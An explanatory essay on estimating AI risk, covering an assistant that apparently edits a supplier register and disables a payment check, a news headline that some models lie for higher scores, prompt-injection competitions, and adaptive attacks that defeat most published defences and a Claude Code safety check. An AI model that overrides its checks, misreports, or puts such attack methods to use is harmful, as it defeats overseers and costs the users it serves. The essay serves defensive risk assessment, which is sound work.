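The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers make 10,000 slips by printing each of 100 texts in 100 fonts, and the errors depend mainly on the text, they have closer to 100 independent trials, and the bound is nearer 3% than 0.03%.

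A clean result also doesn't apply to tasks unlike those in the test. If 9,900 of the 10,000 documents were printed invoices and 100 were handwritten slips, the upper bound on the error rate for handwriting is 3/100, which allows up to 12 wrong drafts a year for 400 slips. If no test document was handwritten, the result sets no bound for handwriting. The analyst may still argue that handwritten slips are similar to printed invoices, but must support this with something other than the number of tests.

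### How often do checks miss the failure?

NHTSA's crash data show why a person assigned to check a system may still fail to prevent an accident. Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 Autopilot crashes, and in 59 of them it had been visible for at least five seconds. In 135 incidents where they could reconstruct the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Drivers crashed even while meeting the requirements of Tesla's attention monitoring. Missy Cummings, who studies automated driving, told Fortune (2024) that the driver's brain has little to do when a system takes over the steering, and that drivers can watch the road while thinking about something else.

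But 82% is not an estimate of *m*, because it covers only crashes. Suppose Autopilot fails to see an obstacle 10,000 times, and drivers take over in time on all but 100 occasions. Then *m* is 1%, but the crash files contain only the 100 failures, and most of those drivers will have braked late. To estimate *m*, investigators would also need data on the 9,900 successful interventions.

The wholesaler can avoid this problem by planting errors. Over a year, the manager slips 50 wrong drafts into the employee's queue, each with the usual green tick, and makes sure the bank will reject any she approves. If the employee misses 10, the estimate for her part of *m* is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 34%. The planted drafts have to resemble the assistant's real mistakes. They also have to be rare, because an employee who often finds errors will check more carefully than one who hasn't seen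 any for months.

### Users who attempt harder tasks

Critics can object that these factors will change. As systems improve, people give them harder work, so an estimate that combines last year's tasks with this year's better model will be too low.

If the slope of METR's curve stays the same, a model's chance of success depends only on the ratio between the length of the task and the model's horizon. If a new model doubles the horizon and users respond by giving it tasks twice as long, the failure rate doesn't change. If they also give it more tasks, the number of failures goes up.

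The total number of errors can rise even when a model improves on every kind of document. Suppose an update halves the assistant's error rates, to 1% on neat slips and 7% on scrawled ones. The bookkeepers are impressed and stop typing out the worst slips by hand, so the assistant now receives 300 scrawled slips a year instead of 100. It produces 3 wrong drafts from neat slips and 21 from scrawled ones, for a total of 24, up from 20 before the update.

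The court cases are consistent with this pattern. Vaquill's count of US entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to mid-October, while models improved greatly. But more lawyers were also using AI, and judges had learned to look for invented citations. Without the number of AI-assisted filings, nobody can tell how much of the rise comes from lawyers using AI for harder tasks or less carefully.

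The objection applies to any estimate that treats *s* and *f* as constants. An analyst can answer it by treating the mixture of tasks as a forecast, with its own uncertainty, and by sampling the logs again after each update. This works because honest users change their habits for their own convenience, not to find slips that the assistant gets wrong, and the changes leave a record.

### Tests show the least a system can do

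Another objection is that tests can understate ability, so they set only a lower limit on it. METR's figure of "at least 16 hours" is explicitly a lower limit.

Because of this limit, the estimate may overstate the risk of ordinary errors. If bookkeepers get better results from the assistant than the testers did, there will be fewer wrong drafts than estimated. The estimate may also be too low, since professional testers may write clearer instructions than a rushed bookkeeper. The company can address both problems by testing the assistant the way its staff use it.

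The objection is more serious for competence-based hazards, which become more dangerous as the system becomes more capable. These hazards are also hard to foresee, and *f* in the four-factor formula covers only failures that somebody thought to look for. Nobody could have used a count of misread slips to predict the losses that followed when the assistant edited the supplier register.

The rule of three still helps with an identified hazard, provided that the test gives the system the same opportunities as real use. Five hundred runs without a change to the register are uninformative if the assistant had no permission to edit it. If it did have permission, the upper bound is 0.6% per run, which allows up to six changes in a year of 1,000 documents. Each change could disable the register check for many later payments, so the wholesaler might reasonably find that bound too high. It could run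 several thousand more tests, or it could withdraw the permission, which would make the estimate unnecessary.

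## Can a deliberate attacker be given a probability?

The wholesaler can assign a rate to its bookkeepers' mistakes, but the sender of the white-text invoice looks for weaknesses and can try another if the company closes one. The company's analyst still needs a figure for the first line of an event tree for attacks, such as the number of doctored invoices a year. Risk analysts have argued at length about whether such a figure can be justified. Much of that argument concerned terrorism, because the US government had to decide which of thousands of possible targets to protect.

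### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

Several of the methods used to set those priorities relied on one formula:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat is the probability that someone attacks, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it happens, and consequence is the loss from a successful attack. If the wholesaler put the chance of receiving a doctored invoice next year at 50%, the chance of paying it at 10% and the loss at €30,000, the risk would be €1,500 a year.

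The argument against this use of the formula has three steps:

1. People assess risks in order to compare decisions. The probability of an initiating event must therefore stay the same whatever the defender decides, or the analyst must estimate it separately for each decision.
2. Attackers choose targets and methods in the light of the defences they see, so the probability of an attack depends on the defender's decision.
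3. An analyst who estimates that probability once and holds it fixed will misjudge how much a defence achieves.

An earthquake passes the test in the first step, because reinforcing a building does not make an earthquake more likely next door. The researcher who found a way around OpenAI's restriction on web addresses shows why an attacker fails it. This conclusion only rules out using one attack probability for every defence, and an analyst could still give a different probability for each.

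In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) also objected that the formula leaves out correlations among its three terms, that the results for separate targets do not add up to a total, and that the scores do not show how best to divide a budget.

The wholesaler's fault tree shows how much a correlation can matter. The supplier register is offline 5% of the time, and a clerk then releases the payment in 40% of cases, so this route lets through 2% of wrong payments. If a fraudster can tell when the register is offline and sends his invoice only then, his chance of success by this route is 40%, although the register and the clerk are as reliable as before. An analyst who multiplied the average threat by the average vulnerability would underestimate the losses by a factor of 20.

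Brown and Cox (2011) similarly point out in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that an attacker who waits for better odds attacks less often but succeeds more often when he does. The "vulnerability" of a target therefore depends partly on how long its attackers are willing to wait, which the formula does not include.

### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first assessment of bioterrorism in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 disease agents by risk, using an event tree that ran from a terrorist group's decision to attack to the casualties. Dozens of experts supplied probabilities for steps such as the choice of target and pathogen, much as they might for the failure of a reactor part.

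A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the work at the department's request. In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (National Academies, 2008), it objected that the probabilities of the terrorists' decisions did not depend on how much harm an attack could do. If a new vaccine made one pathogen almost harmless, the terrorists in such a tree would still choose it as often as before.

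In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five members of the committee (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) argue that if experts had assessed the attacks of 11 September 2001 in this way, they would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center and to the choice of planes as weapons. Multiplying these probabilities would have made the risk look insignificant.

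A small probability can be correct, since any attack described in enough detail was unlikely beforehand. But it is a mistake to multiply the probabilities of an attacker's choices as if the choices were unrelated. Suppose four choices each have a probability of 0.1. If they are independent, the whole plan has a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the attacker picks the target first and the other three choices follow from it, the probability is 1 in 10. Treating such choices as independent breaks Paté-Cornell's rule that each probability must take the earlier events as given. The 2006 assessment allowed for some dependence between steps, but not for the dependence created by the attacker's purpose.

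The committee advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults. Some of these had nothing to do with attackers; for instance, the model of disease spread was more detailed than the medical data could support. Three years later, Brown and Cox complained that the department was still promoting the same kind of method. Brown had sat on the committee, so their paper is not a fully independent second opinion.

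### When the attacker knows more than the analyst

Estimating how likely an attack is can change what an attacker does if he sees the estimate. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who sees the ranking. He may avoid the top two because the defender is probably ready for them, and the bottom two because they would probably fail. He then chooses the middle one, so the experts are wrong. Another attacker may have no idea which attack would work and copy the experts' first choice. The experts are then right, but they would also have been right if they had ranked the attacks at random.

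A defender can avoid both problems by keeping the ranking secret, so Brown and Cox add an example in which nothing leaks. An attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Both sides believe plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B 60%, and a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget against one plan, which reduces the deaths from it to 100,000, or split the budget, which reduces the deaths from either to 200,000. Before choosing, the attacker may be able to investigate whether a plan would work.

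| What the attacker can find out | Chance he attacks A | Chance he attacks B | Expected deaths if the defender protects only against B | Expected deaths if the defender splits the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing decisive | 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

If the attacker learns nothing decisive, he picks B, and the defender should concentrate on B. If he can test B, there is a 40% chance that he finds B would fail and turns to A, so splitting the budget is better. The defender's opinion of the two plans is the same in every row, and only the attacker's opportunity to investigate differs.

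Brown and Cox suggest that a defender who does not know which row applies should choose the option with the least bad worst case. Here that means splitting the budget, because its worst case is 144,000 expected deaths rather than 342,000. They also claim that the defender's risk is lowest in the last row, because the attacker then attacks only 72% of the time. That row does have the fewest attacks, but it does not have the fewest expected deaths. An attacker who has tested both plans attacks only when he will succeed, so his overall chance of success is 72%, compared with 60% for one who has learned nothing.

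Past data can mislead a defender too. In another of their examples, again with invented numbers, some attackers are much more skilled than the rest.

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with attack B as with attack A. Attack A has the better overall record only because elite attackers have nearly always used it. A defender who sees only the totals in the bottom row, such as a company that logs attacks without knowing who is behind them, will conclude that attack A is four times as likely to succeed and spend its money on stopping it. If the new defence drives elite attackers to attack B, they will succeed more often than before.

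### Probability as the analyst's knowledge

Brown and Cox were answering Ezell and colleagues, who had defended the formula in 2010. In the passages Brown and Cox quote, Ezell and colleagues hold that all probabilities are "conditional on our current state of knowledge", for terrorism as well as natural hazards. This is probability in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, a degree of belief. An analyst who would rather bet on an attack next year than on rolling a six is giving the attack a probability above one in six, whatever the attacker is planning.

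Ezell later added that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied that analysts cannot consider what only the terrorists know. They also cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts' forecasts of political and military events were slightly less useful than random guesses. Experts on invoice fraud may do better, because they see many cases and soon learn whether they were right.

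Their reply proves less than it seems to, because the defender in the example with the two plans can still work out that the attacker will attack B with a probability of 0.6. She doesn't know what his investigation will reveal, but she only has to know that he can investigate. Brown and Cox accept this, and say that analysts should model the attacker's future information. The example with elite attackers is harder to answer, because a defender who doesn't suspect that two groups exist can't model them.

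Ezell's argument explains what an attack probability means, but it does not justify keeping that probability fixed when comparing defences. Without learning anything new, an analyst can assign one probability to an attack on A and a different one to an attack on A if A is protected.

Ezell also complained that toy examples do not show that the alternative methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. That is true, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula leads to a bad decision in practice.

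### Two systems and one budget

Suppose a company runs two AI systems. A successful attack on system A would cost €100,000 and one on system B €60,000. Each attack succeeds half the time, and 80% of past attacks were on A. In thousands of euros, the expected loss per attack is:

0.8 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 40 + 6 = 46

A new safeguard would cut the success rate on A to 0.1. If attackers keep to the old split, the expected loss falls to 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 + 6 = 14. But an attack on A now does an average of 10 in damage, while an attack on B still does 30. If all the attackers move to B, the expected loss is 30. The safeguard then reduces the expected loss by 16, half the reduction of 32 under the old split.

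This difference can change which safeguard the company should buy. For the same money as protecting only A, it might instead cut the success rate to 0.25 on A and 0.4 on B. An attack would then do an average of 25 in damage on A or 24 on B, so the expected loss would be between 24 and 25 however attackers split between the two. Protecting only A looks much better under the old split, with an expected loss of 14, but the loss rises to 30 if all the attackers move to B.

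The company can choose between these options without knowing the exact attack probability. If a share *s* of attackers would stay with A after the company protects it, the expected loss is 10*s* + 30(1 − *s*), or 30 − 20*s*. Protecting only A is therefore the better choice if more than about 30% of attackers would stay, and the worse one if fewer than 25% would. An analyst may be able to judge whether the share is above or below this range even if she could not defend an exact figure.

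The loss per attack also doesn't reflect changes in the number of attacks. Suppose the company faced ten attacks a year, eight of them on A. If those eight attackers move to B, the company loses 300 a year. If they give up, only the two attacks on B remain, and the company loses 60 a year. The loss per attack is 30 in both cases.

How fast attackers switch targets depends on what they can see. The National Academies committee assumed that large investments in defence can't be hidden, but thought that a government could sometimes keep secret how well it would cope after an attack. If attackers can't see the safeguard on A, they may go on dividing their attacks as before until enough of them have failed. During those months the company would record a loss per attack close to 14, but it should not expect that figure to last.

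### Treating the attack as a decision

The committee proposed replacing experts' probabilities for a terrorist's choices with decision nodes in the tree, where the terrorist takes whichever branch leads to the greatest expected damage. Events that nobody chooses, such as whether a device works, keep their probabilities. The analyst then calculates which attack the terrorist would choose, and the result changes whenever the defences do. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, developed this approach into a model in which the defender invests, the attacker responds, and the defender then limits the damage. They demonstrated it on a bioterrorism problem with made-up data.

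These models need a list of the attacker's options. The committee recommended red teaming, in which people play the terrorists, as a fairly cheap way to find options that defenders have overlooked. It warned that such exercises reveal weaknesses but do not show which of several defences is the best investment.

The models also require an assumption about what the attacker wants. The committee assumed that terrorists try to maximise the damage that the defender tries to minimise, and cited a captured al-Qaeda training manual in support. If the terrorists want something else, the defender does no worse than the model predicts. The committee called this assumption very conservative and thought it was good management. It could be expensive for a company, because a thief wants money he can keep and may ignore the system whose failure would hurt the company most.

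In the example with two systems, before the company added the safeguard, an attack on A did an average of 50 in damage and an attack on B did 30. Attackers who wanted to maximise the damage would therefore all have chosen A, but one in five chose B. Those attackers must have wanted something else, or believed something different about their chances.

Adversarial risk analysis, which Ríos Insua, Ríos and Banks proposed in 2009, allows for such differences. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios and Rios Insua, 2010) describes its purpose as predicting the actions of "intelligent others". The analyst assigns probabilities to the possible values of each thing she doesn't know about the attacker, such as how much he values each target and how likely he thinks he is to succeed. A computer draws one value for each unknown, works out which attack an attacker with those values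 would prefer, and repeats this many times. The share of draws that lead to an attack on A is the probability of an attack on A. The analyst repeats the calculation for each defence she is considering.

In the example, attacks on A and B used to succeed equally often, so the 80% of attackers who chose A presumably valued it more. After the company adds the safeguard, an attack on A is only a fifth as likely to succeed as one on B. Only attackers who value A more than five times as highly as B will still choose A, perhaps because they have a grudge or a buyer for its data. The analyst cannot tell from the old split how many such attackers there are. If the analyst thinks they are 30% of all attackers, the expected loss is 24.

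The method replaces a guess about the attackers' actions with a guess about their aims. This is often an improvement, because some evidence about aims, such as the price of stolen data, does not depend on the company's defences. The method is less useful when nobody understands the attacker's aims. It also usually assumes that attackers choose their best option, though many settle for one that has worked before.

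### Designing against a defined attacker

Nuclear regulators have mostly avoided the question. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals for power plants in 1986, it left out sabotage because it saw no basis for measuring that risk. Plants must instead be able to defeat the attackers described in a "design basis threat". The American version, whose details are secret, includes vehicle bombs, cyber attacks and a well-trained armed group that may have help from an insider. Guards must regularly fight off mock attackers.

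Security planners still use part of the accident assessment. A fault tree shows which combinations of pumps, valves and cables would have to fail for the reactor core to melt, so it also shows which rooms they need to guard. They ignore the failure rates, because a saboteur who reaches a pump can disable it deliberately.

This approach produces a requirement that inspectors can test without forecasting how attackers will react. The wholesaler could define an attacker who can email any document, knows how the register check works and can register as a supplier under a false name, but has nobody inside the company. It could then check whether he can get paid. Phoning the real supplier would stop him from substituting an account number, but he could still bill the company for goods that nobody ordered. The manager would learn that she needs to match invoices to orders, and nobody would have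 to estimate how many such fraudsters exist.

But someone has to choose the defined threat. A regulator that includes a truck bomb and leaves out a missile has made a judgement about likelihood and cost without writing down a number that others could dispute. A plant that meets the requirement may still be defenceless against a slightly stronger attacker. The definition can also go out of date. For example, a definition that assumes amateurs cannot write working attack code becomes useless once an AI tool can write it for them. Nor can the wholesaler tell from passing the test whether to spend its next €10,000 on stopping fraudsters or on handling handwriting.

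Touzet and colleagues compared five sectors, including nuclear power, aviation and cybersecurity, and found that all five combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic assessment of other risks. They want the same for advanced AI, but think that developers cannot yet give strong guarantees about models whose workings are opaque. A company can still guarantee some things about the software around the model, for example that it gives the assistant no way to pay an account that is not on the register.

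The two approaches are sometimes combined. *Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure* describes how the US water sector adopted such methods from the nuclear sector. The water sector's standards use a design basis threat but are still based on calculating risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence.

### Models of AI-enabled cyber attack

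Cyber attacks are common enough for analysts to try to quantify them. SaferAI, the organisation where Touzet and most of her co-authors work, has built nine quantitative models of AI-assisted cyber attacks. Each covers one combination of attacker, target and method. One covers ransomware attacks on small companies by attackers in the middle of a five-level scale, which runs from hobbyists to the most capable state agencies.

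The models estimate the expected loss per year as a product:

Loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each necessary step, given that the earlier steps have succeeded. These steps can include getting into the network, gaining higher privileges and moving on to other machines.

The modellers first estimated every factor for attackers without AI, mostly using data from before 2024, and had a cybersecurity expert review the values. To estimate how much AI changes each factor, they used two sets of test tasks: Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They asked experts how likely a given attacker would be to complete a given step with help from a model that could solve the tasks up to a certain difficulty.

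Nine cybersecurity experts answered such questions for the ransomware model. Each gave a best guess, a lower and an upper bound, and their confidence that the true value lay between the bounds. Experienced forecasters then moderated a discussion of the experts' disagreements, and the experts answered again. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so the modellers used human experts for only one full model. They also tried language models as substitutes. The language models' answers roughly matched the experts' on probabilities but were more conservative on quantities such as the number of attackers.

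A computer then drew random values from the experts' ranges and combined them into a distribution of annual losses. Both the estimated loss and its uncertainty rose with the ability of the AI. Gaining higher privileges was a bigger obstacle than moving between machines for attackers without AI, but a smaller one for attackers with the best AI of late 2025. A company can use a result like this to decide which step to defend, even if it does not trust the estimate of the total loss.

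The total is harder to trust. The modellers treat the factors as independent and assume that defences stay the same as AI improves, so the models are open to Cox's objection about correlations. Touzet and colleagues themselves criticise published work on risk quantification for neglecting such dependencies. The modellers acknowledge these limits and warn against using the estimates directly for decisions. They had not checked the results against real incidents before publishing them.

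In an online discussion of the models, a critic objected that the number of attacks could rise sharply once attacks become very profitable, and that companies losing a lot of money would improve their defences. Multiplying independent factors leaves out both effects.

An invented example shows how large the first effect can be. Suppose a fraud brings in €30,000 and works once in 100 attempts, so an attempt earns €300 on average. A thousand people are each considering one attempt, and their costs are spread evenly between €100 and €1,100. The attempt is worthwhile for 200 of them, and two succeed. Better AI then doubles the success rate to 2%, so an attempt earns €600. Now 500 people try, and ten succeed. An analyst who held the number of attackers fixed would have predicted four successes. If the victims then start phoning their suppliers and the success rate drops to 0.3%, an attempt earns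 only €90, which is less than any attacker's costs, so the fraud stops.

One of the modellers agreed that a single figure for attacks per attacker does not capture such changes well. He said they could link the factors with copulas, mathematical functions that tie uncertain quantities together so that high values of one tend to go with high values of another. The experts would then also have to estimate the strength of each link, and he was not sure the models would improve if those estimates were poor. Copulas can represent a tendency for profitable frauds to attract more attackers, but a company considering a new safeguard needs to know how attackers would respond to it, which requires some account of their costs and aims.

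The critic preferred to ask experts directly for the total annual damage, because they could then allow for anything they thought important. The modeller replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that when they answer a broad one, each may have a different scenario in mind. A detailed model also shows where the risk comes from. The critic countered that if experts agree on every narrow question but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about the structure of the model, and combining their narrow answers hides that disagreement.

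The modellers would like to collect both kinds of estimate in future and use the direct ones to find where their breakdown is unrealistic. A large gap between the two would be a reason to recheck the number of attackers and attempts, the factors most likely to change when an attack becomes worthwhile. It would not show which estimate was more accurate, because the experts who estimate the total know no more about the attackers' plans than those who estimate the parts.

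## What do measured attack success rates tell an assessor?

SaferAI's modellers had to ask experts for most of their numbers. Researchers can also measure one factor in such a model, the chance that an attack succeeds, by attacking AI systems themselves and counting the results. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The wholesaler's analyst could use such a rate to estimate the chance that the assistant obeys a doctored invoice, but first she has to know what it is a share of.

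### Per attempt, per task or per campaign

Suppose a tester tries to trick the assistant into making ten different wrong payments and sends 20 doctored invoices for each. Four of the 200 invoices work, producing two of the ten payments. The success rate is 2% per attempt, which is roughly the chance for an attacker who tries once, and 20% per attacked task. A campaign is a series of attempts by one attacker at one goal, so 20% is also the success rate for campaigns of 20 attempts.

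The same ambiguity affects the largest tests. In March and April 2025, the security firm Gray Swan held a public competition in which almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break rules, for a share of $171,800 in prizes. The agents ran on 22 models and worked in 44 simulated job scenarios, each with rules to follow. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes, or 3.4% per attempt. The paper's own average is 12.7% because it divides by user sessions. Every model broke the rules in every scenario, so the rate per scenario was 100%.

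The session rate was 5.7% when participants typed their attacks to the agent and 27.1% when they hid them in material the agent read. The wholesaler's attackers send invoices, so the second rate is the relevant one, and an analyst who used the overall average would underestimate it by more than half.

Comparing success rates in different units can also make one attack look better than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The study's researchers allowed the first method 392 answers to each harmful request and counted a success if any of them was harmful, but judged the second on a single answer. Even a request that works only once in 100 tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues then gave harmful requests to an older model,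 Llama 2, without a jailbreak. With 50 tries each, on a setting that made the answers vary widely, 83% of the requests succeeded. In an earlier comparison, which used a different judge, most jailbreaks scored below 60% on that model.

The judge, usually another AI model, makes mistakes too. If it marks a share *t* of real successes and a share *u* of failures as successes, a system with a true rate *a* will on average have a measured rate of *ta* + *u*(1 − *a*). These mistakes matter most for robust systems. If the true rate is 0.5%, a judge that catches every success but mislabels one failure in 100 will give a measured rate of about 1.5%, three times the true rate.

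### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An analyst who has a rate per attempt can convert it into a rate per campaign if the attempts are independent. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, as in a clean test. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. The chance rises to about 10% with 100 attempts and about 63% with 1,000. While *k* × *p* is small, the chance is close to *k* × *p*, so doubling the attempts nearly doubles it. As *k* × *p* grows, the chance levels off, because many campaigns would already have succeeded with fewer attempts.

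A developer can therefore accurately say that a model resists 99.9% of attacks even though a persistent attacker is more likely than not to succeed. The formula also applies to many attackers who each try once. But it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent, and neither is true of real attacks.

### How real attempts depart from the formula

Some developers and testers publish success rates for both single and repeated attempts, so assessors can check the formula against them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*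 (2026). Because the tests differ, the rows can't be used to rank the models.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a screen | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

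The formula overestimates every time, most likely because attacks on some targets never succeed, or succeed very rarely. If 37% of the targets in the Opus 4.5 test were immune and each attempt on the others had a 7.5% chance of success, the average success rate would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after 10 and 63% after 100, almost exactly as measured. Other mixtures would fit these three rates equally well. Attacks on the "immune" targets might also succeed after 10,000 attempts, and a test of 100 attempts cannot rule that out.

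Assuming a constant success rate can also underestimate the risk, because attackers learn from earlier attempts. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance of success on the first attempt, and this rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further attempt as he learns what the system reacts to. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 19%, compared with 2% if the chance had stayed at 0.1% per attempt.

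Attackers also learn from one another. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on another Gray Swan competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Several models began to fail more often after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an attack that worked and reused it. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

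Defenders can cut a campaign short. If a chatbot's provider bans an account after 30 attempts and the attacker cannot open another, a *p* of 0.1% gives him a 3% chance of success, however many attempts he had planned. The formula overestimates his chance unless the analyst uses the number of attempts the provider allows. Bans are less useful against someone who attacks through documents, since he needs no account with the provider.

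Attempts can also succeed or fail together. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the more robust models, at least half worked again. Suppose a fraudster sends the same invoice to 1,000 companies that use the same assistant. If one invoice in 500 is worded in a way that works, and such an invoice works at half the companies, the average success rate is still 0.1% and the expected number of victims is still one. But the chance that any company loses money is 0.2%, rather than the 63% the formula gives, and about 500 companies would then lose money at once. That difference would matter much more to an insurer covering all 1,000 companies than to any one of them.

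### Defences under adaptive attack

The danger of ignoring attackers' ability to learn is clearest in tests of defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero, usually measured with a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence, used plenty of computing power, and got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

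One model trained to resist prompt injection let through 2% of the attacks in a standard collection but 96% of adaptive attacks. Against two defences that rely on carefully worded instructions to the model, adaptive attacks raised the success rate from as low as 1% to above 95%. The strongest of four detectors that screen for suspicious text still missed 71% of the adaptive attacks. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of scenarios used to compare participants with an automated attack, the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded every time.

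For these rates, the attacker could revise each attack many times before the team counted it. The team wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much work it took. An analyst therefore can't use 96% as the chance that the next doctored invoice will work, but she can conclude that a rate measured with old attacks may be almost unrelated to the rate against someone who studies the defence.

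Commercial products have the same problem. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a commissioned test of an automatic safety check in Claude Code ran 72 scenarios ten times each without a successful attack, and that a security researcher then succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small number of targeted attempts. By the rule of three, 720 runs with no successful attack put the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.4%, but only for attacks like those in the test.

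### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

A test may be too small to reveal rare failures, even if attackers never adapt. A developer might try a few thousand harmful requests before release, and the public will then send billions of requests of every kind. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, proposes a way to estimate failures too rare to appear in the test.

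They begin by measuring more than success or failure. A model's answers vary, so each request has its own probability of producing the harmful answer, even if the model refuses nearly every time. The chance of at least one harmful answer to *n* different requests is a more general version of the formula for repeated attempts:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Much of this risk usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a larger sample will contain requests with even higher ones. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one request in *n* exceeds, then *Q*(*n*) rises with *n*, and Jones and colleagues found that −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks by roughly the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. They fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend the line to larger *n*.

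Suppose a test of 1,000 requests shows that one request in 100 has a probability above one in a million, and that one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The values of −ln *Q* are then 13.8 and 9.2, so the factor is 9.2/13.8, or two-thirds.

| *n* | −ln *Q*(*n*) | *Q*(*n*) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
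| 100,000 | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The riskiest request the developer has seen succeeds once in 10,000 tries, but the developer should expect the riskiest of 100,000 such requests to succeed about once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

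An analyst who works in tenfold bands can tolerate an error of up to a factor of ten. The more serious limit is that the method depends on the public's requests resembling the test requests and on attackers not adapting. It therefore works better for a crowd of unsophisticated or honest users than for a skilled opponent. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little computation but is lower than the probability of getting any useful answer. A smaller experiment with whole answers gave similar results.

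### Figures for the models of 2026

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, compares several models on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report results from it. Both sets of figures are for an attacker who gets 15 attempts.

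| Model | Developer | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64.7% | Fakti |
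| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% | iAfrica |

A company has reason to doubt a ranking when the developer that published it comes first. The tracker partly supports this ranking, since it places Anthropic's models close behind Google's. The spread between models is also too large to be measurement error, and the wholesaler could reduce its risk considerably by asking which model its assistant runs on.

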